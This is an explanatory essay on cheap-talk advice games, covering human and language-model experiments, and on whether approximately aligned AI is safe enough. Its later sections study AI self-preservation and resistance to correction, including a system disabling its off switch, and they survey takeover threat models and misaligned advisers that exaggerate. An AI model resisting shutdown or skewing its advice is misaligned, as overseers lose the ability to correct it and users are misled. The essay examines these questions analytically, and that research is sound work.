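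### Receivers waste much of the extra information

The receivers gained nothing from this extra information at a bias of 4. They earned 66 points on average, but would have earned about 72 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Choosing the best action after each message would have earned them about 77. We calculated the last two figures from the counts that Cai and Wang report.

Receivers discounted high claims, but not by enough. After hearing "7," they chose 4.8 on average, while the average state was 4.1. Some took the message literally and others subtracted the full bias of 4, so a sender couldn't know how a receiver would interpret his message. Senders earned about 7 points more than in equilibrium, because receivers' actions were too high on average.

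Receivers did better in another session, where a given error reduced payoffs less and senders could send an explicitly vague message such as "1 or 3." They earned 3.5 points more than they would have in the best equilibrium at a bias of 1.2, and 3.9 more at a bias of 2. So whether overcommunication helps the principal seems to depend on the details of the game.

Practice didn't bring play closer to equilibrium. In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds at a bias of 4. Receivers earned an average of 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, while babbling would have given them 71.6. To check whether receivers were simply deferring to an expert, Cai and Wang also gave senders a signal that was random one time in ten. Messages remained about as informative, and receivers trusted them about as much.

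### Play at zero and at small biases

People communicate almost perfectly when their interests don't conflict. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had 118 students in Taiwan play a game with states 1 to 5 and then a simpler one with states 1 to 3. When the bias was zero, senders in the larger game told the truth in 237 of 245 cases, and receivers followed the message in 241. In the simpler game, every sender told the truth, and receivers departed from the message in only 2 of 542 cases. Babbling is an equilibrium in both games, but people who share a language and a goal evidently don't play it.

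Gordon and colleagues' argument about ordered messages also predicts this, although these players had an especially easy task. Their messages were the same numbers as the states, so they didn't have to work out a code.

The evidence about small positive biases is weaker. Cai and Wang's bias of 0.5 is one-sixteenth of the distance between the lowest and highest states, and the states are 2 apart, so full revelation is still an equilibrium. Their receivers nevertheless lost a fifth of the value of information in the main sessions, which Cai and Wang attribute to mistakes and to players trying things out. Those sessions had only 70 observations at this bias, but the two sessions with modified rules added 200 more, and receivers there lost 17 and 32 percent of the value. None of these three experiments tests a state that can take almost any value, where full revelation is no longer an equilibrium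 and a small bias should do the most harm relative to its size.

Minozzi and Woon (2016) used many states, messages and actions, but with two competing senders whose preferences were private. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more over time until communication broke down. A short experiment may therefore overstate how informative advice from competing experts would remain. Cai and Wang, by contrast, found steady behavior with one sender and a known bias.

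### Two explanations for overcommunication

One explanation is that people dislike lying. Kartik's model, described earlier, shows how such a dislike can support precise but inflated reports. Hsieh and Wang cite experiments by Uri Gneezy in which people lied more when they gained more from the lie or when it hurt the other person less. In the paint example, a lie that a trusting homeowner believes raises the painter's payoff by b² and lowers hers by b². A smaller bias therefore gives him less to gain from lying, but it also reduces the harm that might deter him. If he also had a fixed dislike of lying, however slight, it would outweigh the gain once the bias was small enough.

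The other explanation is limited strategic depth. Level-k models start with a truthful sender and a trusting receiver at level 0, and at higher levels senders exaggerate and receivers discount, much as in Miura and Yamashita. In level-k models, though, the level is the number of steps ahead that a person reasons.

Hsieh and Wang list the messages that each level sends when the states run from 1 to 5 and the bias is 1.

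| Sender | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Messages can't go above 5, so with each further step of reasoning, a sender gives the same message in more states. A level-3 sender reveals only whether the state is 1, as in the best equilibrium. If most people stop after a step or two, they reveal more than that.

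When Hsieh and Wang fitted the model to their data, 12 to 14 percent of senders were level 0 in both games. The share at level 1 was 39 percent in the five-state game and 25 percent in the three-state game, where more senders were level 2 and play was closer to equilibrium. Part of that difference comes from the games themselves, since a level-2 sender in the three-state game already plays the equilibrium strategy. Even so, the simpler game led senders to reveal less, which suggests that some of the extra information senders reveal comes from not thinking the game through.

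Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their players to a level. The mix of levels, with some random noise, roughly reproduced both the informative messages and the near-equilibrium payoffs. Senders were often paired with receivers at a different level, and the resulting gains and losses tended to cancel out.

### A direct test of the two explanations

Fitting a model to behavior can't show what people were thinking, so Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had two people share each role and write to each other about what to do before choosing. The sender team learned whether a color was blue or green and said "Blue," "Green" or "Either." The receiver team then chose X, Y or Z. The table gives the payoffs.

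| Receivers' choice | If the color is blue | If the color is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | Senders get 80, receivers 80 | Senders get 30, receivers 10 |
| Y | Senders get 10, receivers 10 | Senders get 10, receivers 80 |
| Z | Senders get 50, receivers 50 | Senders get 50, receivers 50 |

If the color is blue, the senders and the receivers both want X. If it is green, the receivers want Y, which is the worst result for the senders. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receivers learn nothing and choose Z, and everyone gets 50.

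Receivers actually earned 57.6 on average, so there was overcommunication. But when the color was green, senders said so in only 4 percent of their messages. They sent "Either" 53 percent of the time and the lie "Blue" 43 percent. "Either" was true, and receivers who took it literally would choose Z, which was profitable for the senders, while a lie that receivers believed would earn the senders only 30.

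The senders also stated how they thought the receivers would respond. They expected receivers to take every message literally in 42 percent of cases and to give the equilibrium response in only 7 percent. Given these beliefs, 85 percent of messages were the best choice for the sender's own payoff. Research assistants found a concern for payoffs in 95 percent of the written exchanges and a wish to tell the truth for its own sake in 6 percent.

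The same people also played a dice game without an opponent that paid more for higher reported numbers. Maximizing earnings meant always reporting a six, but only 60 percent of reports were sixes. Many people gave up money to be truthful, but their honesty with dice poorly predicted how they behaved as advisers. They also did not treat opponents differently in rounds that counted toward those opponents' pay.

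These results favor strategic thinking as the main explanation, but they don't rule out honesty as a contributor. Ninety-three percent of the true messages were also best responses to the sender's beliefs, so in most of these cases honesty and strategy would have led to the same message. People trying to persuade a teammate may also prefer to write about money rather than conscience. The conflict in the green state was large, so the experiment provides little evidence about advisers who would gain almost nothing by lying.

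Minozzi and Woon found that models of limited step-by-step reasoning and of learning could explain only part of the exaggeration they saw, which looked more like a simple habit of adding something to the truth. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the same habit across 25 years of experiments. Drawing on a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim, it reports strong support for the prediction that senders convey less information as preferences diverge, but little or none for the prediction that they divide the states into intervals. The habit might arise partly because laboratory messages are usually numbers, which a sender can easily increase.

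### Language models report the state plus their bias

In a preprint, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the painter's role, with the same payoffs as in the paint example. Each prompt contained the state, the model's bias, the payoff formulas and a request for one short message to a receiver. They tested biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They kept some prompts neutral, told the model to maximize its own payoff in others, and stressed accuracy and honesty in the rest.

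The researchers first planned to test four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including further variations, they logged 39,569 messages. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

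The researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal parts and measured how much the messages revealed about which part contained the state. A score of 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

| Bias | Information in the best equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

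The models overcommunicated far more consistently than people do. They used intervals only when the prompt suggested it, and mostly reported the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state exactly. Even a receiver who takes the report literally loses at most b², the loss from delegating the decision, which is much less than her loss in the best equilibrium.

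A model that always added exactly its bias would score 1 at every bias, so the decline to 0.82 must come from messages that didn't follow this pattern or from decoding errors.

High information scores don't show that the models were honest. A level-1 sender that expects a trusting receiver also names the action it wants. Telling the models to be honest instead of to maximize payoff made almost no difference. But a bare "0.41" could be a recommendation rather than a false claim that the state is 0.41. The study didn't include a question about how the models expected the receiver to respond, so its results can't distinguish these readings.

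### What the models could do when told more

Hasani Balyani and colleagues next told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, but not where the borders are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

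This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the intervals from the payoffs, since the formula is a standard result that probably appears in their training data. The researchers tested this by giving the models an interval count that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false count, giving labels such as "Interval 9," so its earlier success may have come from applying a known formula to whatever number it received.

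The reasoning models seem to have identified the players' interests. When asked directly which action each player would prefer, they got both right in 41 of 45 tests, compared with 39 of 60 for the other models. Yet none of them used the equilibrium intervals unless the prompt mentioned them.

### How much the language-model result can show

The models had nothing to gain from being vague, because the receiver was a statistical decoder rather than a player. The researchers fitted it to each model's messages after collecting them, so it learned to subtract whatever the model had added. Against such a decoder, a model that reports the state plus the bias has a loss of b², or 0.0001 at a bias of 0.01. Using the equilibrium intervals would give it a loss of 0.0034. The model is in the same position as an agent who can commit to a reporting rule, and such an agent prefers full revelation. Hasani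 Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't show what models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

The researchers also corrected two errors in their planned analysis. The original decoder read only the first number in a message, so it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. GPT-5.5 therefore received an information score of 0.17 in a test where it had mostly stated the equilibrium intervals correctly. The corrected score was 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium value. The second error was in the formula for counting intervals, which could never return more than two.

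Neither error affects the main finding, which anyone can check by comparing the number in each message with the state. The researchers also checked the stated intervals against the text, without a decoder, and released the messages and code.

The bias is the most artificial part of the design. The prompt assigned it as an exact number, and the models added that number to the state. A model that had acquired a bias in training might not be able to state it, and the receiver wouldn't know how much to subtract. The near-perfect communication in this experiment depends partly on the sender and receiver both knowing the exact bias, as the standard theory also assumes.

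### Language-model agents in games with more or less conflict

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) varied the conflict of interest between players, but in games where neither player has private information. Pairs of small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, repeatedly chose between actions A and B. The four games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where B always gives a player a higher payoff but both do better if both choose A than if both choose B, to a game called Harmony, where A always gives a player a higher payoff and both do best if both choose A. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

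The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 64 to 19 percent on average. The reduction was similar whether interests clashed (46 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma) or coincided (44 in Harmony). Messages also raised the average payoff in every game. In the advice experiments with people, by contrast, talk becomes less useful as interests diverge, but steadiness of action doesn't measure how much a message reveals.

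The results without messages show that shared interests alone don't ensure a good outcome. In Harmony, each agent would have earned the most by always choosing A, whatever its partner did. Yet in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents, both alternated between A and B for all ten rounds.

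## Whether approximate alignment of AI is enough

Nobody has written down everything people want from an AI system, and training doesn't reproduce a developer's intentions exactly. So an AI system's objective will probably differ at least slightly from the objective of the people it serves. If the difference is small, the system is approximately aligned. AI safety researchers disagree about whether approximate alignment is enough, partly because they mean different things by "small."

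### Two views of a slightly wrong objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that slightly wrong values could destroy nearly all the value of the future. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but doesn't care whether the discovery or the friend is real. Yudkowsky thinks losing any one of several such dimensions of value would leave the future worthless. He has compared the problem to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to the person being called.

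Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more hopeful in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. If its overseer presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to. Christiano argues that such a system doesn't need to share her values exactly. Even if it knows her preferences only roughly, it can work out that she would like it to understand them better. When it helps design a successor, it will try to give the successor her preferences instead of its own. He calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because systems that start anywhere in it should move toward acceptable outcomes.

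The two arguments rely on different kinds of closeness. Yudkowsky's imagined minds share most human values but lack one entirely, and he doesn't discuss a mind with a tiny error in every value. Christiano's argument requires a system that accurately predicts a few of its overseer's judgments, such as whether she would object to being misled. He thinks these are easy to predict, even for a system with a poor model of her other preferences.

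Christiano writes that close values are not enough if a system accepts correction only because correction serves its long-term values, since a slight divergence from its overseer's values would then make the two adversaries.

Both positions still have defenders. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques and understanding. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replied the same month, drawing on Christiano's work. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 percent likely.

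### When one value is missing

Suppose an AI system divides a homeowner's renovation budget among ten things she values equally, such as plumbing, insulation and wiring, but its objective omits the wiring. Her loss depends on how the ten values combine.

The values might multiply, so that a house without wiring is worth nothing to her however good the rest is. Suppose her payoff is ten times the tenth root of the product of the ten budget shares, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if any share is zero. The system's payoff is nine times the ninth root of the product of the nine shares other than wiring. The values might instead add, with her payoff proportional to the sum of the square roots of the shares. The table shows what happens as the system moves money from wiring to everything else.

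| Share spent on wiring | System's payoff if values multiply | Her payoff if values multiply | Her payoff if values add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

When the principal's payoff is the sum of the things she values, an agent whose objective covers nine-tenths of them gets her 95 percent of the best payoff, but when her payoff is their product, the same agent gets her zero.

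The multiplying case is consistent with the earlier result that a principal who delegates loses at most 2ε. The two payoffs differ by only 0.1 for an even split, but by 1 for the plan the system chooses. Since ε is the largest difference over all plans, it is 1 here, and the principal can lose everything without exceeding the bound. Yudkowsky's missing dimension therefore creates a large payoff gap, even though most of the objective is correct.

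*On the fragility of values* makes a similar distinction. It argues that defining values is the fragile step, but that values are reasonably robust once someone has written them out fully as a utility function, because a system that maximizes that function plus some other goal can still run the world well.

The table also shows why correction matters, since a homeowner who stopped the system when it had halved the wiring budget would lose only 2 percent. In a more general study in 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective indefinitely makes the principal's payoff arbitrarily low. They also showed that the principal can do better if she can update the objective along the way.

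### Errors that optimization finds

An objective can also cover everything the homeowner values and still contain a few serious errors. Suppose the system chooses among 1,000 renovation plans whose worth to her is evenly spaced from 0 to 1. It rates 999 exactly right but rates the worst plan at 1.01, so its average error is about 0.001. It chooses the worst plan because that plan has the highest rating, and she gets a plan worth 0 instead of 1.

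A random check of 50 plans would miss the mistaken rating 95 percent of the time, but the system always finds it because it picks the plan with the highest rating.

This system would score highly on some measures of alignment. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose a measure that puts the principal's and agent's payoffs on a common scale, then subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. They leave the choice of distance open, but their conditions rule out the largest difference. If we use the root-mean-square distance and weight all plans equally, the system that picks the worst plan scores 0.94.

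A small enough average error does limit the loss. If the system chooses among N plans and its average error is m, its errors add up to Nm. The homeowner's loss can't exceed the error on her favorite plan plus the error on the plan the system chooses, so it is at most Nm. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the average error must be below 0.0001 with 1,000 plans and below 0.0000001 with a million. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved related results in 2024 for systems that learn a reward function from data. A low enough expected error guarantees a good outcome, but for any fixed error there are data distributions under which optimization can still lead to a bad outcome.

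### Would a nearly aligned system resist correction?

If the system's payoff is within ε of the homeowner's for every plan available to it, including plans in which it disables its off switch, then resisting her can lower her payoff by no more than 2ε. Christiano's warning about adversaries seems to suggest that even a tiny payoff gap is dangerous, but under this condition she would lose little even if the two were adversaries.

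Resistance to being stopped becomes dangerous if the system's payoffs differ greatly from the homeowner's for some plans that nobody has checked. She then loses her chance to stop the system when she needs to. Corrigibility is valuable because it might protect her from errors whose size she doesn't know.

To illustrate the basin, suppose each new AI system adds an error of 0.01 to its understanding of what people want. If every system passes on all of its error, the total can reach 0.2 after 20 generations. If each corrigible system first removes half of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds 0.02. The second case assumes that every system keeps trying to remove errors, but Christiano accepts that a large enough drift could disrupt corrigibility, and that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin.

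Christiano's argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and he says that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures of reliability. In a passage Christiano quotes, Yudkowsky objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle it explicitly considers.

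Researchers have since tried to build corrigibility into the objective. A system that can't achieve its goal while it is off has a reason to avoid shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that goals concerned only with the next step often avoid this problem but reduce performance. It proposes a way to change a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts correction, and tests the method in gridworlds, very simple simulated environments. Those tests can't show whether a much more capable system would stay corrigible.

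### Well-aligned systems that work against one another

The 2ε bound applies when one agent controls every action. Sourbut and colleagues consider several people who each delegate to a separate AI system. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2, but if both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront.

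Suppose each car has exactly its passenger's preferences. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers would have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues show that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and always chooses its best response.

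They call this a problem of cooperation and distinguish it from control, which concerns whether each agent follows its own principal's preferences. Each car's payoff is already identical to its passenger's, so closer alignment between the two can't help here.

### Competition between misaligned providers

In other settings, several AI systems can protect a user better than one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who can consult systems from several providers, none of which has to be well aligned with her. The paper instead assumes market alignment, which means that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of her payoff for every action and state.

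Two painters with opposite biases satisfy this condition exactly. If one wants 0.3 of a drum more than the house needs and the other wants 0.3 less, the average of their payoffs is

−(a − s)² − 0.09,

which is the homeowner's payoff minus a constant. Either painter alone is too biased to give her any useful advice by cheap talk.

In the model, each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse, much as a company does when it deploys an AI system with fixed weights. In one version, the user then evaluates all the systems and chooses the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

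Suppose it were lower. Any provider could then win her over by offering the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use, which would raise her payoff by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs follows hers to within ε before and after the change, so it would rise too. At least one provider would therefore gain by making the offer, and the original situation was not an equilibrium. (Providers in this model care about what the user does, not about whether she chooses them.)

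The providers have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the judge convicts and nothing if she acquits. The defense attorney gets the judge's payoff only if she acquits, so the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's.

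If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney describes all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough that the judge acquits everyone described that way. The judge averages 5/3, the same as with no advice. But the prosecutor averages only 2/3, and he could get 4/3 by revealing the truth about every defendant. In any equilibrium between the two advisers, the judge gets the full 2.

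Commitment is just as important as alignment, because if the advisers can only use cheap talk, babbling remains an equilibrium even when ε is zero. Collina and colleagues say that cheap-talk models may become more relevant as AI agents change over time and retain more between interactions.

### How likely market alignment is

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each of which favors the drugs of the company that sponsors it. Each drug has only one maker, so these biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part. But a bias that every system shares remains in any weighted average of them. If every system also values prescribing something over prescribing nothing by an extra 0.3 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the best constant reduces ε only to 0.15, however many systems compete.

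Market alignment could also arise if every developer tries to match the user's payoff but makes random errors. With 100 actions, 100 states and a tolerance of 0.05, Collina and colleagues' formula requires about 2,900 systems to make market alignment 99 percent certain. The systems' errors must also be independent, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

For a more realistic test, the researchers asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's. They then had the same model judge the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of scores had about half the squared error of the best single set. For film ratings, where the target was the average human rating, it had about a quarter of the best single set's squared error. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the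 best single set, so the errors weren't just independent noise.

These results measure average squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. The researchers did calculate a version of ε that counts only the outcomes that matter for the proof, using simulated markets with up to five or six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the 2ε guarantee, and it usually rose considerably when a second provider entered.

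They acknowledge that their user is unrealistically capable, since she makes the best possible use of every system and draws correct conclusions from what she hears. In another version, she reports her current beliefs in each round and sometimes chooses a slightly worse action. The guarantee is then very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even with only two actions, the part of the bound that covers her estimation error stays above 0.1 unless the conversation lasts more than 10 quadrillion rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

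### A single adviser who always wants the same thing

A user with only one provider can't rely on competition. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) calculate how much that provider might still help her. In their model, the user guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The provider wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, and it commits to a rule for what it reports to her.

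Suppose a contractor inspects n walls for rot and wants the homeowner to repair as many as possible. Without advice, she makes the right decision on R₀ walls on average. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the contractor advises her using the rule that is best for himself, she is right about at most (n + R₀)/2 walls on average. His advice can therefore remove at most half of her expected errors. Since she can get at least half the walls right on average by guessing, his advice multiplies her expected number of right decisions by at most 3/2.

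This is an upper limit, and she may gain nothing. Suppose each wall has a one-in-four chance of rot, independently of the others. The contractor reports rot in every rotten wall and in a third of the sound ones. A wall he reports as rotten has an even chance of being rotten, which is just enough to make her repair it. She repairs half the walls and makes the right choice for three-quarters of all the walls, the same as if she had ignored him and repaired none. Yachbes and Tardos prove that she never gains when the walls are independent. She can gain when they are related. In one example with six facts, her score rises by about 26 percent.

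The contractor and the homeowner want opposite things for every sound wall, so their interests are far from aligned. If he instead got 1 for each correct decision, as she does, plus a bonus of less than 1 for each repair, he would want the right decision on every wall and could tell the truth. The 3/2 limit therefore applies to advice from a strongly misaligned system, not to advice from one whose payoff is close to the user's.

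### When a tool that disagrees is more useful

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) find in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that a user who makes mistakes can do better with a misaligned tool than with an aligned one. In their example, a navigation app shows Alice two of three possible routes. Only the first route has any value to her, but she mistakes the second for the best one time in ten. An app that ranks the routes as she does shows her the first and second, so she picks the right one 90 percent of the time. An app that ranks the third above the second shows her the first and third, and she always picks the right one.

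Song and colleagues compare pairs of tools that are identical except that one reverses the user's order for two items.

| Items that the tool reverses | Fairly accurate user | Very error-prone user |
|---|---|---|
| The best item and a worse one | Worse off | Worse off |
| Two items that are nearly the best | Worse off | Worse off |
| Two lesser items far apart in her ranking | Can be better off | Worse off |
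| The two least valuable items | Better off | Better off |

The result in the third row depends on how much more valuable some other item is. In one example, the items are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, and the user gains when the tool reverses the order of the second and third. She gains because the tool shows her the item worth 2 less often, which makes her less likely to choose it over the one worth 100.

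"Misaligned" here means the tool ranks the options differently from the user, not that a tool with a different payoff function can serve her better than a teammate. If an app had exactly Alice's payoff and knew which routes she confuses, it would also leave out the second route. The result is therefore a warning against training a tool to imitate a user's rankings when the goal is to help her choose.

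The same tool usually serves many people, so it can't closely match all of their preferences. If 99 percent of users want one thing and 1 percent want the opposite, a tool that maximizes their total payoff will follow the majority, and the minority may do worse than if they had chosen alone. Song and colleagues show that a little randomness can sometimes make the tool useful to everyone. When the tool occasionally offers an unusual option, users who strongly prefer it will probably choose it, while the others will mostly ignore it.

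### How far the advice models apply to AI

In the paint example, the agent always wants the same extra amount, and both people know how much. Few AI systems are likely to have such a simple bias. A system might be accurate about most subjects and badly wrong about a few, and its developer and users may not know which.

Suppose a system's answers are off by 0.01 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and by 0.5 in the remaining one. A user who follows every answer has an average squared error of about 0.00035, and the one bad answer accounts for more than two-thirds of it. Eliminating all the small errors would help her less than preventing the large one.

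The advice models also assume that the principal discounts what the agent says, which is why she loses more from a small constant bias than a trusting listener would. Many people take an AI system's answers at face value. That helps them if the bias is small everywhere, but exposes them to the full effect of any large error.

The agent's side of the model may not fit either. An AI system might learn to exaggerate as the painter does if its training rewarded it for the actions that users take, but a small error in its objective doesn't by itself make it exaggerate. If it just reports the action that is best by its own objective and users follow the report, the result is the same as delegation.

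If the system is strategic, its advice can be modeled as a single round of cheap talk, but a deployed model with fixed weights also resembles, in some ways, an agent who has committed to a reporting rule. Commitment improves advice only if the principal knows the rule, and users can't read a model's reporting rule from its weights. They have to infer it from past answers, which are weak evidence of how the model will report in new situations.
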